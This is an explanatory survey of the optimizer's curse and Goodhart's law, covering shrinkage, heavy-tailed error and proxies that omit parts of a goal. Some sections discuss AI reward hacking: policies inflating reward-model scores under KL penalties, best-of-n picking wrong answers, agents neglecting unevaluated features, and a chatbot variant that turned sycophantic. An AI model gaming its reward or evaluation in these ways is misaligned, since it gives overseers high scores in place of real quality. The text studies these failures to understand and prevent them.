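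The statistician Andrew Gelman stresses in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the curse is an overoptimistic estimate, not a bad decision. An analyst who picks the highest of three equally noisy estimates has made the best available choice. The harm comes when someone uses that estimate for something else, such as setting a budget.

*Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) separates the error in the winner's estimate from regret, which is how much worse the chosen option is than the best one. Suppose the board believes its chosen school deserves a 74, but the school really deserves a 68 and the best school deserves a 70. The estimate is 6 points too high, and the regret is 2 points.

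Reducing the overestimate of the chosen option's quality can increase regret, which is how far the chosen option falls short of the best one. A board could choose a school using half of the pupils' results and estimate its quality from the other half. Luck in the first half does not carry over to the second, so this removes the overestimate due to random error, but the board chooses with less information. Suppose two schools differ by 5 points and the standard error of the measured difference is also 5. With all the data, the board picks the worse school 16 percent of the time, for an average regret of 0.8 points. With half the data, it does so 24 percent of the time, for an average regret of 1.2 points. In simulations by Berman and colleagues, picking the option with the highest average in the full data gave the lowest regret whenever the options differed.

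### When the correction changes the choice

Smith and Winkler recommend correcting the estimates before choosing. The analyst starts with a probability distribution for the true values, called a prior, before seeing the estimates, then uses Bayes' rule to combine it with each one. If the distributions are normal, the analyst multiplies each score's distance from the prior average by R. Statisticians call this shrinkage because it moves noisy estimates towards the average, and the noisiest ones furthest.

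If every score is equally noisy, R is the same for all of them, so shrinkage cannot change their order. The top school's score falls from 3.55 to about 1.77, but every other score also halves, so the same school still ranks first.

If some scores are noisier than others, shrinkage can reverse the choice. Suppose that true values have an average of 0 and a variance of 1:

| | Score | Error variance | R | Shrunken score |
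|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large school | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Small school | 4 | 4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The large school is the better choice even though the small school has the higher score. North Carolina's awards did not account for this difference, so they favoured small schools.

Shrinkage needs no further correction for the number of competitors, because E(V | M) is the average value of all options with a given score and noise, whether they came first out of ten or out of a thousand. Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026) describe an exception in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*. If a company tests a single change many times and reports only the successful tests, all the tests share one true value, and an estimate of it has to account for the unreported results.

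### Why measuring again helps only so far

Measuring each school more often is the obvious way to raise R. If a school's random errors are independent, averaging n measurements divides their variance by n but leaves the systematic error unchanged.

Some lasting errors do no harm to a choice. If an easy test adds 5 points to every school's score, the board will overestimate all the schools but pick the same one. Trouble comes from lasting errors that differ between schools, such as a test that happens to suit one school's textbook. Suppose that V has a variance of 1, each measurement has a random error with a variance of 1, and each school also has its own systematic error with a variance of 0.5. Then

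R = 1 / (1 + 0.5 + 1/n)

For the best of 100 schools, this gives:

| Measurements per school | R | Winner's expected score | Winner's expected goal value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 3.96 | 1.59 |
| 10 | 0.625 | 3.17 | 1.98 |
| Unlimited | 0.667 | 3.07 | 2.05 |

The first ten measurements achieve most of the possible improvement. Even with unlimited testing, a third of the winner's lead is systematic error.

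Repeated testing can also make the board too confident. If it estimates reliability from how closely a school's ten results agree, it will count the systematic error as part of the school's quality, because both stay the same from test to test. It will conclude that the ten-test average has a reliability of 0.94, when the share of its variance due to the goal is only 0.625. It will then shrink the winner's score of 3.17 to 2.97 instead of 1.98.

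Adding judges has the same limit if the judges share their biases. Arbuzov calculates that when the biases of twelve judges correlate at 0.9, averaging their scores reduces bias about as much as using 1.1 independent judges would. Averaging also cuts random noise to 29 percent of one judge's, so the panel is much more consistent than a single judge even though it is almost as biased.

Splitting the data doesn't remove systematic error either. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, studied programs that assign refugees to the cities where they are most likely to find work. Nobody can observe how a refugee would have done in another city, so researchers train a model to predict it. They then often use a model to estimate how much the new assignments would help.

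Bastani and colleagues simulated refugees for whom no assignment to cities could do better than a random one. The usual method of estimating gains still predicted that employment would rise by around 60 percent, which is within the range of 22 to 75 percent reported in published studies of real refugees. This happens because an optimiser picks the cities where its model's predictions are too high, and researchers then estimate the gain using a model with similar errors. Bastani and colleagues also proved that large false gains can occur even when researchers train the second model on separate data. For example, both models may shrink their predictions towards zero for kinds of refugee that are rare in the data, and so make the same errors.

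This doesn't show that the real programs failed. If the original assignments were random, researchers can evaluate a program without predictions by taking the refugees who happened to go where it would have sent them and weighting their outcomes appropriately. One of the teams behind the refugee studies has since done an analysis that doesn't depend on such predictions. But the problem extends beyond refugee studies. Bastani and colleagues found 55 papers on data-driven decisions in the journal *Management Science*, and 53 of them used a model's predictions to evaluate the decisions.

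### Correcting winners in large sets of experiments

Technology companies face the optimizer's curse constantly. They run thousands of A/B tests, which show different versions of a product to randomly chosen users, and they launch the versions that do best. They can use their many past results to estimate how much the true effects vary.

Mudd and colleagues at Meta tested shrinkage on 167 experiments that the company had repeated with new participants. They measured how far each original estimate was from the repeat's result. The average error, multiplied by 1,000, was 1.280 for the raw estimates and 1.121 after ordinary shrinkage, a 12 percent reduction. A more flexible method, which shrinks extreme results less, reduced it to 1.012, 21 percent below the raw figure. The repeats also contained random error, so even perfect estimates of the true effects would not have brought the average error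 to zero.

*SAGE* (2026) describes AI agents that rewrite the instructions for a mental health chatbot. In each of eight rounds, the developers tested new versions on users and normally kept the one that most increased the share of users who came back the next day. The winners' measured gains compounded to 29.4 percent. After shrinkage, which adjusts the estimates for measurement noise, the total gain was 13.2 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 4.4 to 22.7 percent.

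Because the noise was unequal, shrinkage also reversed the order of two winners. The first round's winner had a measured gain of 5.91 percent with a standard error of 5.00, and the fifth round's had a gain of 5.12 percent with a standard error of 2.43. Shrinkage reduced the first-round gain to 1.63 percent and the fifth-round gain to 2.56 percent. The two versions never competed directly, so the reversal did not affect which version the developers kept.

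Shrinkage here corrects for the limited number of users in each test, but it cannot show whether people who return to the chatbot are getting better. One new version had an acceptable effect on returns, but 13.8 percent of its messages were sycophantic (too eager to please), compared with 2.7 percent for the existing version. The developers found this with a separate check and rejected the new version.

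Shrinkage may also change what people test. If a company rewards teams for their raw results, noise raises their expected reward. In the example with 100 options, raising the error variance from 1 to 4 raises the winner's expected score from 3.55 to 5.61 but lowers its expected goal value from 1.77 to 1.12. A team that wants a high score should therefore run many small, noisy tests. If the company rewards shrunken scores instead, the extra noise lowers the team's expected reward.

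In 2024, part of Amazon switched from nearly raw scores to shrunken ones. *Rewarding Noise* (Kessler, 2026) compares five months before the change with the same months a year later. The number of tests fell by about 15 percent, and their typical standard error fell by more than 30 percent. The true effects also seemed to vary more, as if teams were trying bolder ideas. Kessler estimates that the value of testing rose by about 60 percent, even though the company launched fewer than half as many features.

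Amazon changed its rules for launching features at the same time, so the new scores may not explain all of the improvement. In another part of the company that kept raw scores, the number of tests rose and their precision hardly changed. That makes a company-wide trend a less likely explanation, but something else could have changed only in the part that adopted the new scores.

### What if the prior is a guess?

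Readers of Luke Muehlhauser's *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (2011) objected that the right prior is not obvious, and that the correction may just replace one doubtful estimate with another. The choice of prior does matter. A score of 3 with an error variance of 1 shrinks to 1.5 if the true values have a variance of 1, to 0.6 if their variance is 0.25, and to 2.4 if it is 4. An analyst could therefore pick the variance that gives the answer they want.

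One reply is that using the raw score also assumes a prior. It treats R as 1, which holds only if the true values vary infinitely more than the errors, making a huge effect as plausible as a small one. Amazon had in effect made this assumption for years. Its software already offered Bayesian estimates, but Kessler notes that they assumed such an implausibly large variance for the true effects that they were almost identical to the raw results.

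A decision may also need less precision than an estimate. In the two-school example, the large school remains the better choice as long as the true values have a variance below 8, so the board can be very unsure of the variance and still know which school to pick. It needs to know the average more accurately. If the average school scored above about 2.3 instead of 0, the small school would be the better choice, because its noisy score would shrink towards a higher number.

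The best reply is to estimate the prior from the scores themselves, an approach called empirical Bayes. A commenter on Muehlhauser's post illustrates this with ten boxes of gold coins, each marked with an estimate of the number inside. The first estimate, 50, is exact. The other nine are 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54, and each has an error equal to the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die. The box marked 60 looks best.

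The nine noisy estimates average 48.6 and have a variance of about 71.5. The dice alone would produce a variance of 66.5, which leaves only about 5 for real differences between the boxes. R is therefore about 0.07, and the estimate of 60 shrinks to about 49.4, so the box marked 50 is the better choice. In fact, the other nine boxes each contained 45 coins.

But nine boxes are too few for a good estimate of the variance. If the real differences had a variance of 10 instead of 5, the box marked 60 would come out very slightly ahead. Berman and colleagues warn that empirical Bayes is unreliable with few options, and that it can underestimate an option that is far better than the rest. *SAGE* estimated its prior from only 19 versions, and its interval does not include the uncertainty from that step. Its developers also simulated the selection process to estimate the bias more directly, and got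 a total gain of 11.1 percent instead of 13.2. The simulation used the same prior, so it was not a fully independent test.

Even with many options, the prior can have the wrong shape. In simulations by Mudd and colleagues, ordinary shrinkage did best when the true effects followed the assumed normal distribution. When very large effects were much more common than that distribution allows, ordinary shrinkage could do worse than the raw estimates, because it shrank real successes too much.

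Their flexible method reduces this risk by assuming a wider prior for more extreme results. If the error variance and the usual prior variance are both 1 and the prior mean is 0, ordinary shrinkage cuts a score of 3 to 1.5 and a score of 10 to 5. The flexible method cuts them to about 2.1 and 9.6. It beat the raw estimates in every simulation where the prior was wrong. But it treats a very extreme score as a sign of a large effect, which is a mistake if the measurement sometimes produces very large errors.

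Companies can check their priors by repeating some of their experiments, as Meta did. If the shrunken estimates are still higher on average than the repeat results, the prior makes large effects too likely. A school board can do the same by comparing its predictions with next year's results. The repeat can also reveal systematic error, but only if it uses a different kind of test.

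## Why the size and dependence of rare errors decide the outcome

If a clerk types a school's score as 740 instead of 74, that school comes top of the state however good the others are. The reassuring results for the best of 100 schools assumed normally distributed errors, which practically never include such a mistake. Other kinds of error can make hard selection useless or harmful.

Suppose the board considers only schools that score at least t. We want to know how E(V | M ≥ t), the expected goal value of the schools that qualify, changes as the board keeps raising t.

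### Three errors with the same variance

In this example, V is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The error ξ is independent of V and has mean 0 and variance 3. The correlation between the score and the goal is therefore 0.5, whatever the shape of the error's distribution.

The table compares three shapes of error distribution. Normal errors become rare very quickly as they get larger. Laplace errors have exponential tails, so each extra point makes a large error rarer by the same factor. Student's t errors with three degrees of freedom have heavy tails, so doubling the size of a large error makes it only about eight times as rare.

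| Required score | Expected V, normal error | Expected V, Laplace error | Expected V, Student's t error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 1.41 | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 2.59 | 0.82 | 0.31 |
| 100 | 25.0 | 0.82 | 0.03 |

When the required score is low, the heavy-tailed error gives the best results of the three. At a required score of 10, most of the gain is gone, and at 100 the qualifying schools are hardly better than average. With heavy-tailed error, about one school in 900 reaches a score of 10, so such scores are not extremely rare.

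The difference comes from how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. Of the normal errors above 10, about 3 percent are also above 11, and of those above 20, only 0.1 percent are above 21. A school that is one point better needs one point less luck to reach the same score, and this advantage grows at higher scores. Of the heavy-tailed errors above 10, 76 percent are also above 11, and of those above 100, 97 percent are above 101. An error that large is almost as likely to be one point larger still, so a very high score is hardly any evidence of a good school.

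Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, proved a similar three-way result for best-of-n when the goal has a maximum. As n grows, the expected goal approaches its maximum under normal error, approaches a plateau under Laplace error, and returns to the average under heavy-tailed error. They also proved that more selection never lowers the expected goal if the logarithm of the error's probability density never curves upwards. For any other error distribution, there is a goal distribution for which a higher score means a lower expected goal over part of the range.

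### How the proofs work

*When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (Thomas and Kwa, 2023) and their technical follow-up, *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, give the general results for goals without a maximum. In both theorems the error is independent of the goal, and the goal has a finite average.

In the favourable theorem, E(V | M ≥ t) rises without limit if the goal has no upper bound and the error's tail is thinner than any exponential, so that P(ξ > t + 1) / P(ξ > t) shrinks to zero. Normal errors meet this tail condition. Laplace errors count as light-tailed but do not meet it, which is why their column in the table stops at 0.82.

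The proof starts with any goal value, such as 50. A school below 50 needs an error of more than t − 50 to qualify, while a school above 51 needs at most t − 51. As t rises, errors above t − 50 become vanishingly rare compared with errors above t − 51, so almost every qualifying school is above 50. The same argument works for 500 or 5,000, so the expected goal value of qualifying schools eventually passes any level.

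In the unfavourable theorem, E(V | M ≥ t) approaches E(V), the average without any selection, as t grows. The error must be subexponential, which is slightly stricter than heavy-tailed: when two independent errors have a huge sum, one of them almost always makes up nearly all of it. The goal's tail must also be lighter than the error's by more than a factor proportional to t.

The proof divides the qualifying schools into four groups by their goal value. When t is 25, the boundaries might be −4, 4 and 21:

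- Schools below −4 are rare to begin with, and they need an even larger error than the others.
- Schools between −4 and 4 are the great majority. They need errors of between 21 and 29. As t rises, the boundaries at −4 and 4 move outwards much more slowly than t, so the errors that these schools need become almost equally likely. Selection then hardly changes the mix of schools in this group.
- Schools between 4 and 21 need both an unusual goal value and an unusual error, which is less likely than one enormous error.
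- Schools above 21 could qualify largely on merit, but such schools are much rarer than errors of that size.

The schools that qualify therefore resemble a random sample. If the goal has the heavier tail instead, the same theorem, with goal and error swapped, implies that nearly all of a very high score comes from the goal. If both tails are equally heavy, a very high score comes almost entirely from the goal or almost entirely from error, with equal probability.

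Thomas and Kwa also show that selecting by a score with independent error never does worse on average than picking at random. So the board in the example can lose at most what it gained by moderate selection.

### Benign, weak and strong

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, looked at the correlation between score and goal among only the highest-scoring options. They call it weak Goodhart when this correlation falls to zero, so that further optimisation is useless, and strong Goodhart when it becomes negative, so that further optimisation does harm.

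In one of their weak cases, the goal is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the error is exponentially distributed with a mean of 0.1. The score and the goal correlate at 0.94 across all options. But among the top 10 percent of scores the correlation is exactly zero, and the expected goal value stays at 0.90 no matter how much further the minimum score is raised.

The correlation becomes negative when the error follows a power law, because options that need a larger error to reach the required score exceed it by more on average. Suppose the error's density falls with the fourth power of its size. An error known to be above some level then averages one and a half times that level. With a required score of 3, an option with V = 0 needs an error of at least 3, so it scores 4.5 on average if it qualifies. An option with V = 1 needs an error of at least 2 and scores 4 on average if it qualifies,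 so the worse option has the higher average score.

With normal errors, the correlation between the proxy and the goal also falls towards zero among the top scorers, but the expected goal keeps rising. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) call this benign Goodhart in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. In the example with a variance of 3, the correlation drops from 0.5 among all schools to about 0.18 among the top 1 percent. A board therefore can't conclude that its selection has failed because it finds no relation between scores and quality among its top-scoring schools.

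Majka and El-Mhamdi also changed the other two definitions. For them Goodhart is weak if the expected goal stays below some level short of its maximum, and strong if it falls to its minimum. The evenly spread goal with power-law error is thus strong in the 2024 paper but weak in the 2025 one, because the expected goal only falls back to its average. Under the newer definitions, their cases are:

| Goal's tail | Error's tail | Goal and error independent | Goal and error dependent |
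|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Light | Benign | Benign |
| Light | Heavy | Weak, and worse the heavier the error's tail | Strong, and worse the lighter the error's tail |
| Heavy | Light | No Goodhart: the correlation stays positive and the goal reaches its maximum | Not covered |
| Heavy | Heavy | Depends on which tail is heavier | Not covered |

The two entries for dependent cases each come from one family of examples, so they are less general than they look. For the first, Majka and El-Mhamdi assumed that the goal V and the error ξ are jointly normal and that the goal has the larger variance. If the error has the larger variance, a higher score can predict less of the goal. For example, if V has a variance of 1, ξ has a variance of 4, and the two correlate at −0.8, each extra point of score predicts a third of a point less of the goal. Ordinary validation would reveal this problem, because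 the score and the goal correlate at −0.45 before anyone selects.

In their strong example, the goal is never negative and averages 1, and the error tends to be largest where the goal is smallest. When the error's density falls with the cube of its size, requiring a score of 30 reduces the expected goal to about 0.001. If the density falls with the fourth power instead, the error has a lighter tail, but the expected goal drops to about 0.00004, because a huge error is then even stronger evidence that the goal value is tiny.

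El-Mhamdi and Hoang had already constructed a worse example. Their error averages zero and has the same variance at every value of the goal, so the problem can't be detected from its bias or spread. But the error's tail is slightly heavier where the goal is lower, and the expected goal falls without limit as the requirement rises.

### A well-behaved error that still spoils the choice

Light tails and a lack of bias at every goal value are not enough, even with normal distributions. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives a counterexample in which V is normal with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The error is normal with a mean of 0 and a variance of 4 when V is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise.

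Working through the tails gives a limit of 1 for the expected goal, whereas the paper gives 0. An option can reach a high score t in two ways. It can have V ≥ t and no error, with a probability that shrinks roughly like e^(−t²/2), or it can have V between −1 and 1 and a large error, with a probability that shrinks much more slowly, roughly like e^(−t²/8). At t = 10, the first probability is less than 1 in 10²³ and the second is about 4 in 10 million. So virtually every option that scores this high has V between −1 and 1.

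Within that range, an option with goal value v needs an error of t − v. Its relative likelihood among the winners is approximately

e^(−v²/2) × e^(−(t − v)²/8), which is proportional to e^(tv/4 − 5v²/8)

As t rises, the term tv/4 outweighs the other term, and the winners concentrate near v = 1, the largest value in the range. At t = 100, a V close to 1 is nearly 40 billion times as likely as a V close to 0. The expected goal is about 0.57 at t = 10, 0.77 at t = 20 and 0.96 at t = 100.

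A limit of 1 is better than no selection, but still poor. If the error had a variance of 4 for every option, the expected goal would be about a fifth of the score and would rise without limit. Measuring the best options perfectly made the outcome worse, because errors can no longer raise their scores, and they lose to mediocre options whose scores are raised by error.

The limit depends on which options are noisy. If the noisy options were those with V between −3 and −1, the limit would be −1, which is worse than choosing at random. More generally, Gui and colleagues proved that when errors are normal and the goal has a limited range, if the error is most variable at a single goal value, the expected goal converges to that value. They explain that differences in spread affect the likelihood of an extreme score s in proportion to s², while differences in the goal affect it only in proportion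 to s.

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, applied the same idea to questions with right and wrong answers. Suppose the reward model's scores are normal for both kinds of answer, and correct answers score higher on average but wrong ones vary more. Best-of-n at first picks more correct answers as n grows. Eventually it picks almost none, because the best of many wrong answers outscores the best of the correct ones. The top scores draw level at roughly

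n = exp[(μ₁ − μ₀)² / 2(σ₀ − σ₁)²]

where μ₁ and σ₁ are the average and standard deviation for correct answers, and μ₀ and σ₀ are those for wrong answers. If the averages differ by 1 and the standard deviations by 0.25, this happens at about 3,000 answers. If the standard deviations differ by 0.5, it happens at about seven. The formula is only a rough guide, partly because it ignores how common correct answers are.

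In practice, the error probably depends on the real value in some way. Thomas and Kwa expect ambitious plans to vary more in real value and to be harder to judge, although some excellent work, such as a formal proof, is easy to check. A reader of their post objected that assuming independent error misses the main worry, that a proxy works in familiar situations but stops working in others. For example, smiling faces usually indicate happy people, but they wouldn't in a world full of artificial smiling faces. This is the extremal case in Manheim and Garrabrant's list, and no assumption about random noise describes it well.

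### Why a KL penalty may not help

Developers who use a reward model's scores to train a language model usually maximise its average reward minus a penalty proportional to its KL divergence from the original model. The penalty is meant to keep it close to texts that the original model would have written, where developers hope the reward model's errors stay small.

Kwa and colleagues proved that this can fail when the reward is heavy-tailed, as it will be if its error is heavy-tailed and the goal is light-tailed. For any average reward and any KL divergence above zero, there is a model with a higher average reward and a smaller divergence. They construct one by making texts with a reward above t a little more common, raising their total probability to c/t. This increases the average reward by roughly c or more. The divergence goes to zero as t rises, because extreme rewards in a heavy-tailed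 distribution are already common enough that the change adds little divergence.

For example, suppose the original model's chance of a reward above t is 1/t³. Rewards above 1,000 then occur once in a billion texts. Making them occur in 1 percent of texts raises the average reward by at least 10 and requires about 0.22 bits of divergence from the original model. Making rewards above a million occur in one text out of 100,000 also raises the average by at least 10, but requires only 0.0004 bits. If the chance were e^(−t) instead, either change would require about 14 bits.

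In the second heavy-tailed case, 99,999 of every 100,000 texts are no better or worse than before. Kwa and colleagues show that if the goal itself is light-tailed, its average can hardly change when the divergence is this small. The developers would see a large gain in reward and a reassuringly small divergence, but little or no improvement in what they wanted.

The theorem shows that such models exist but doesn't show that training will find them. With a fixed penalty, Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that both the reward and the divergence will grow, so real improvement remains possible. They are more worried about training that holds the divergence at a fixed target. Once the average reward is large, making the rare bad texts more extreme raises it further, and the model can lower its divergence by letting its ordinary texts get worse. This argument rests on a simple model rather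 than on observation. The weakness is also specific to KL divergence. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that a penalty based on Rényi divergence limits the inflation of rewards for a broad class of heavy tails.

### Measuring the tails of reward models

Kwa and colleagues also examined two real reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and a 7-billion-parameter model called Starling. They used each to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a chat model. The smaller model's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on the written texts looked roughly normally distributed. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, with an outlier that could indicate a heavy tail.

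Random samples rarely include extreme scores, so the researchers also used a search algorithm to look for token sequences that Starling would score very highly. The best one scored only about 1.9 points above the chat model's average, and the chat model was extraordinarily unlikely to generate it. Generating it 1 percent of the time would raise the average reward by only about 0.02 and require about 19 bits of divergence. So this search found nothing like the enormous rewards, reachable with little divergence, that the theorem requires.

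That is mildly good news about two models that are small by 2026 standards. But it concerns the score M, and the theorems about selection depend on the error ξ. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors, because heavy tails in the error and the goal would otherwise have to cancel out. They don't show whether the errors depend on the goal. Researchers have seen real quality fall as they optimised reward models harder, and Kwa and colleagues think dependence is the likely explanation if the errors are light-tailed.

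In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) estimated a tail for each of 500 prompts, using 1,024 responses per prompt, and found a wide range from light to heavy. Their rewards lie between 0 and 1, so by a heavy tail they mean that many responses score close to the maximum. The theorems concern a different kind of tail, and the two sets of measurements can't be compared directly. Their estimator is also noisy with fewer than 50 responses.

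Checking the quality of the top-scoring answers is more informative than studying the scores alone. Gui and colleagues did this for 13 reward models on five kinds of task with checkable answers, using 32 answers to each question. In six of the 65 combinations of model and task, all involving writing code, the top eighth of answers by score were correct less often than the average answer. A measure of the spread of the top scores did not help predict where limiting n would help. The quality of the top answers in one half of the data predicted this very well for the other half, but so did the reward model's overall accuracy at ranking answers.

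### How far data can reach

No finite sample can show that the error distribution has a light tail. Suppose someone checks 1,000 answers and finds no enormous errors. The 95 percent upper confidence bound on the rate of such errors is still about 3 in 1,000. At that rate, 1,000 new answers would contain about three enormous errors on average, and someone who picked the highest-scoring answer would probably pick one of them.

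Gui and colleagues quantify this. If one answer in 100,000 has a very wrong score, these answers can change the average result of best-of-32 by at most about 0.03 percent of the goal's range. They could go undetected in a test with n = 32 and still dominate the choice at n = 1,000,000. If the rare errors have a heavy tail, the expected goal value eventually returns to its average as n grows, however rare the errors are.

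A mildly heavy tail can also go unnoticed until n is large. Gui and colleagues simulated Student's t errors, which are always heavy-tailed but get closer to normal as the degrees of freedom increase. With 2.5 degrees of freedom, the expected goal clearly peaked and fell before n reached 512. With 30, it was still rising at 512, although in theory it must eventually fall. If answers are either right or wrong, half of them are right, and the error has three degrees of freedom, the best choice of n is 11.

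Strictly speaking, a language model's rewards can't be heavy-tailed, because the model reads texts of limited length and so has finitely many possible inputs. But Kwa and colleagues estimate that even for their short texts there are more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible token sequences, far too many to search. Over any range developers can reach, the scores may behave as if the tail were heavy.

Whether this matters depends on how hard someone intends to optimise. A developer who has checked 32 answers to each question can see how best-of-n performs up to n = 32 and reasonably choose n from that range. Choosing n = 10,000 because the curve was still rising at 32 means guessing about answers nobody has seen.

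## What happens to the parts of the goal that the proxy leaves out

A reading test can be free of measurement error and still leave out curiosity. If a school has a fixed number of teaching hours, every hour it moves to reading comes from something else, and that loss does not appear in the score.

### One budget for everything

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this problem by describing the state of the world as a list of features, such as reading skill, curiosity and health. The goal V depends on all the features and rises with each one if the others stay the same. The proxy M includes only some of the features, and it rises with each one it includes. Every feature has a floor, the lowest level it can reach. Every feature also uses resources, so a state is possible only if the total it uses is within the amount available.

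Their example is a system that recommends content to users. V is the sum of four features: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of the four features cannot add up to more than 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy because the other two are harder to measure.

Suppose the system starts with revenue and engagement at 1 and diversity and well-being at 7, so V is 16. As the system shifts resources towards the proxy, V rises to 20, when all four features are at 5, then falls back to 16 when revenue and engagement reach 7 and the other two fall to 1. If the lowest value each feature can take is zero, M is highest when revenue and engagement are at about 7.07 and diversity and well-being are at zero, which makes V about 14.1. This final shift raises M by about 0.14 points and lowers V by almost 2.

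The early gains occur because each additional unit of a feature uses more of the budget than the one before. Lowering diversity from 7 to 6 frees 13 units of the budget, while raising revenue from 1 to 2 uses only 3. Later, lowering diversity by one frees less than raising revenue by one uses. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own simulations, V ended below its starting value whichever two features they put in the proxy.

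### Why the omitted features end at their floor

The central theorem is that maximising M drives every feature it omits to its floor. The proof starts with a state that supposedly has the highest possible M, but in which curiosity, which M omits, is above its floor. Lowering curiosity slightly leaves M unchanged and frees some of the budget. Spending that on reading, which M includes, raises M, so the original state did not have the highest possible M. The same argument works for every omitted feature.

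The proof doesn't depend on how much anyone values the omitted feature, so it holds even for something people care about more than everything in the proxy. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* points out that the proof also covers proxies that were never part of the goal. For example, someone may count steps only because active people tend to be healthy. If steps and health compete for the same resources, maximising steps reduces health to its minimum, however closely the two were correlated before.

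This result depends on the model's assumption that the features compete, so that lowering any one of them always frees resources for the rest. But curious children may learn to read faster, in which case a school that neglected curiosity would lower its reading scores too. Holmstrom and Milgrom's bonus formula includes a similar case, in which teaching one skill makes it easier to teach the other.

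The theorem also assumes that only M guides the optimisation. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) adapts Holmstrom and Milgrom's model to AI systems whose behaviour depends partly on the evaluation and partly on the goal itself. Such systems put too little effort into the features that the evaluation omits, but they may still put in some.

Suppose a teacher has ten hours to divide between reading and curiosity, and progress in each equals the square root of the hours spent on it. The ideal division is five hours on each, which gives a total V of 4.47. If the score and the goal each supply half of her motivation, she spends eight hours on reading and two on curiosity, and V is 4.24. If only the score matters to her, she spends all ten hours on reading, and V is 3.16. Wang and Huang prove that there is always some loss compared with the ideal division,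 but not that the teacher does worse than she did before anyone introduced the score.

The problem is expected to grow as AI agents get more tools, because the quality of the work depends partly on how the agents combine them. Ten tools make 45 pairs, and 100 tools make 4,950. Evaluators would fall behind if they had to check each pair separately, but a good test of the finished work might cover many pairs at once.

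### Neth's example

Neth works through a case with only two features, x and y, which could be happiness and beauty, or reading and curiosity. The goal is V = x + y, the proxy is M = x, both floors are zero, and the budget is

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20

The best state allots 10 to each feature, so x and y are both about 3.32 and V is about 6.64. Maximising M pushes y down to zero. This still uses 1, since 2^0 = 1, and leaves 19 for x, so x and V are both about 4.25.

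Whether this is a loss depends on the starting point. The table assumes that the optimiser raises x without changing y until the budget runs out, and then lowers y.

| | Start at (3, 3) | Start at (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| V at the start | 6 | 4 |
| V when the budget runs out | 6.58 | 6 |
| V when M is at its maximum | 4.25 | 4.25 |

Starting from (3, 3), maximising the proxy loses 1.75 points. Starting from (2, 2), it gains 0.25 points, but stopping when the budget ran out would have gained 2.

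In this example, the discrepancy ξ = M − V equals −y. It starts at −3 or −2 and ends at zero, so the proxy equals the goal only after the optimiser has destroyed everything the proxy left out. Someone who checked only the gap between M and V would conclude that the proxy had improved.

### When the end is worse than the start

The theorem shows where the omitted features end up, but not whether that makes things worse overall. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell answer this with a condition that Neth calls Compactness. It requires that, for any given amount of value, all states far enough out in any direction either exceed the budget or are worth less than that amount, even when the floors are ignored.

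They prove that this condition holds if and only if, for any chosen level of V, a low enough floor under an omitted feature guarantees that maximising any such proxy will push V below that level. In Neth's example, lowering the floor of y from 0 to −1 would reduce the final V to about 3.29, which is lower than even its value at (2, 2). With a floor of −10, V would end at about −5.7.

Neth has two objections. First, Compactness shows only that optimisation would be harmful if the floors were low, and they may not be. The example satisfies Compactness, yet someone who starts at (2, 2) ends up better off. Second, the condition excludes every goal with a limit on how bad things can get. For example, the function 1/(1 + e^(−(x + y))) always lies between 0 and 1 and ranks all states in the same order as V. If we replace V with this function, Compactness fails, but the optimiser still ends in the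 same corner, which is still worse than (3, 3).

Neth proposes two other conditions. One, Minimal Balance, requires that at least one omitted feature is above its floor in every state where V is as high as possible. Maximising M puts all the omitted features at their floors, so under this condition it cannot reach the best state. The example satisfies the condition, because y is 3.32 in the best state. But maximising M can still raise V above its starting value, as the start at (2, 2) shows.

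Actual Balance is a stronger condition. It requires that some omitted feature is above its floor now, and that every possible state with that feature at its floor is worse than the present one. When this condition holds, maximising M must end in a loss. It holds at (3, 3), where V is 6, because no state with y = 0 is worth more than 4.25. It fails at (2, 2), where V is only 4.

Neth finds Actual Balance plausible in many real cases. A university department that maximised its number of publications might eventually publish papers of no significance, and no number of those would make it as good as it is today. But the condition comes close to assuming the conclusion, because the theorem already shows that significance falls to its minimum, and Actual Balance adds only that this is worse than the present. The condition is still useful because it makes clear what people need to argue about.

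It also requires only weak assumptions about the goal. Actual Balance requires only a ranking of states from better to worse, not a scale with equal steps, and Minimal Balance requires only agreement on which states are best. This suits a goal like education, for which nobody has such a scale. But a ranking can't show how large the damage is. On the version of V that runs from 0 to 1, moving from (3, 3) to the corner lowers V only from 0.998 to 0.986.

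If the scale is meaningful, Neth suggests comparing the loss from maximising the proxy with the effort needed to do better. In the example, maximising the proxy falls about 2.4 points short of the best state. Finding out the true goal and pursuing it is worthwhile if the effort is equivalent to a smaller loss than that.

Both conditions concern the state where the optimisation ends, and the theorem makes no assumptions about the route or the speed, so neither condition determines when the damage begins. In the table, V rose at first only because the optimiser used the spare resources before it reduced y. An optimiser that cut y sharply while raising x a little would lower V from the first step. Neth accepts that a result about the short run would need stronger assumptions about how the optimisation proceeds.

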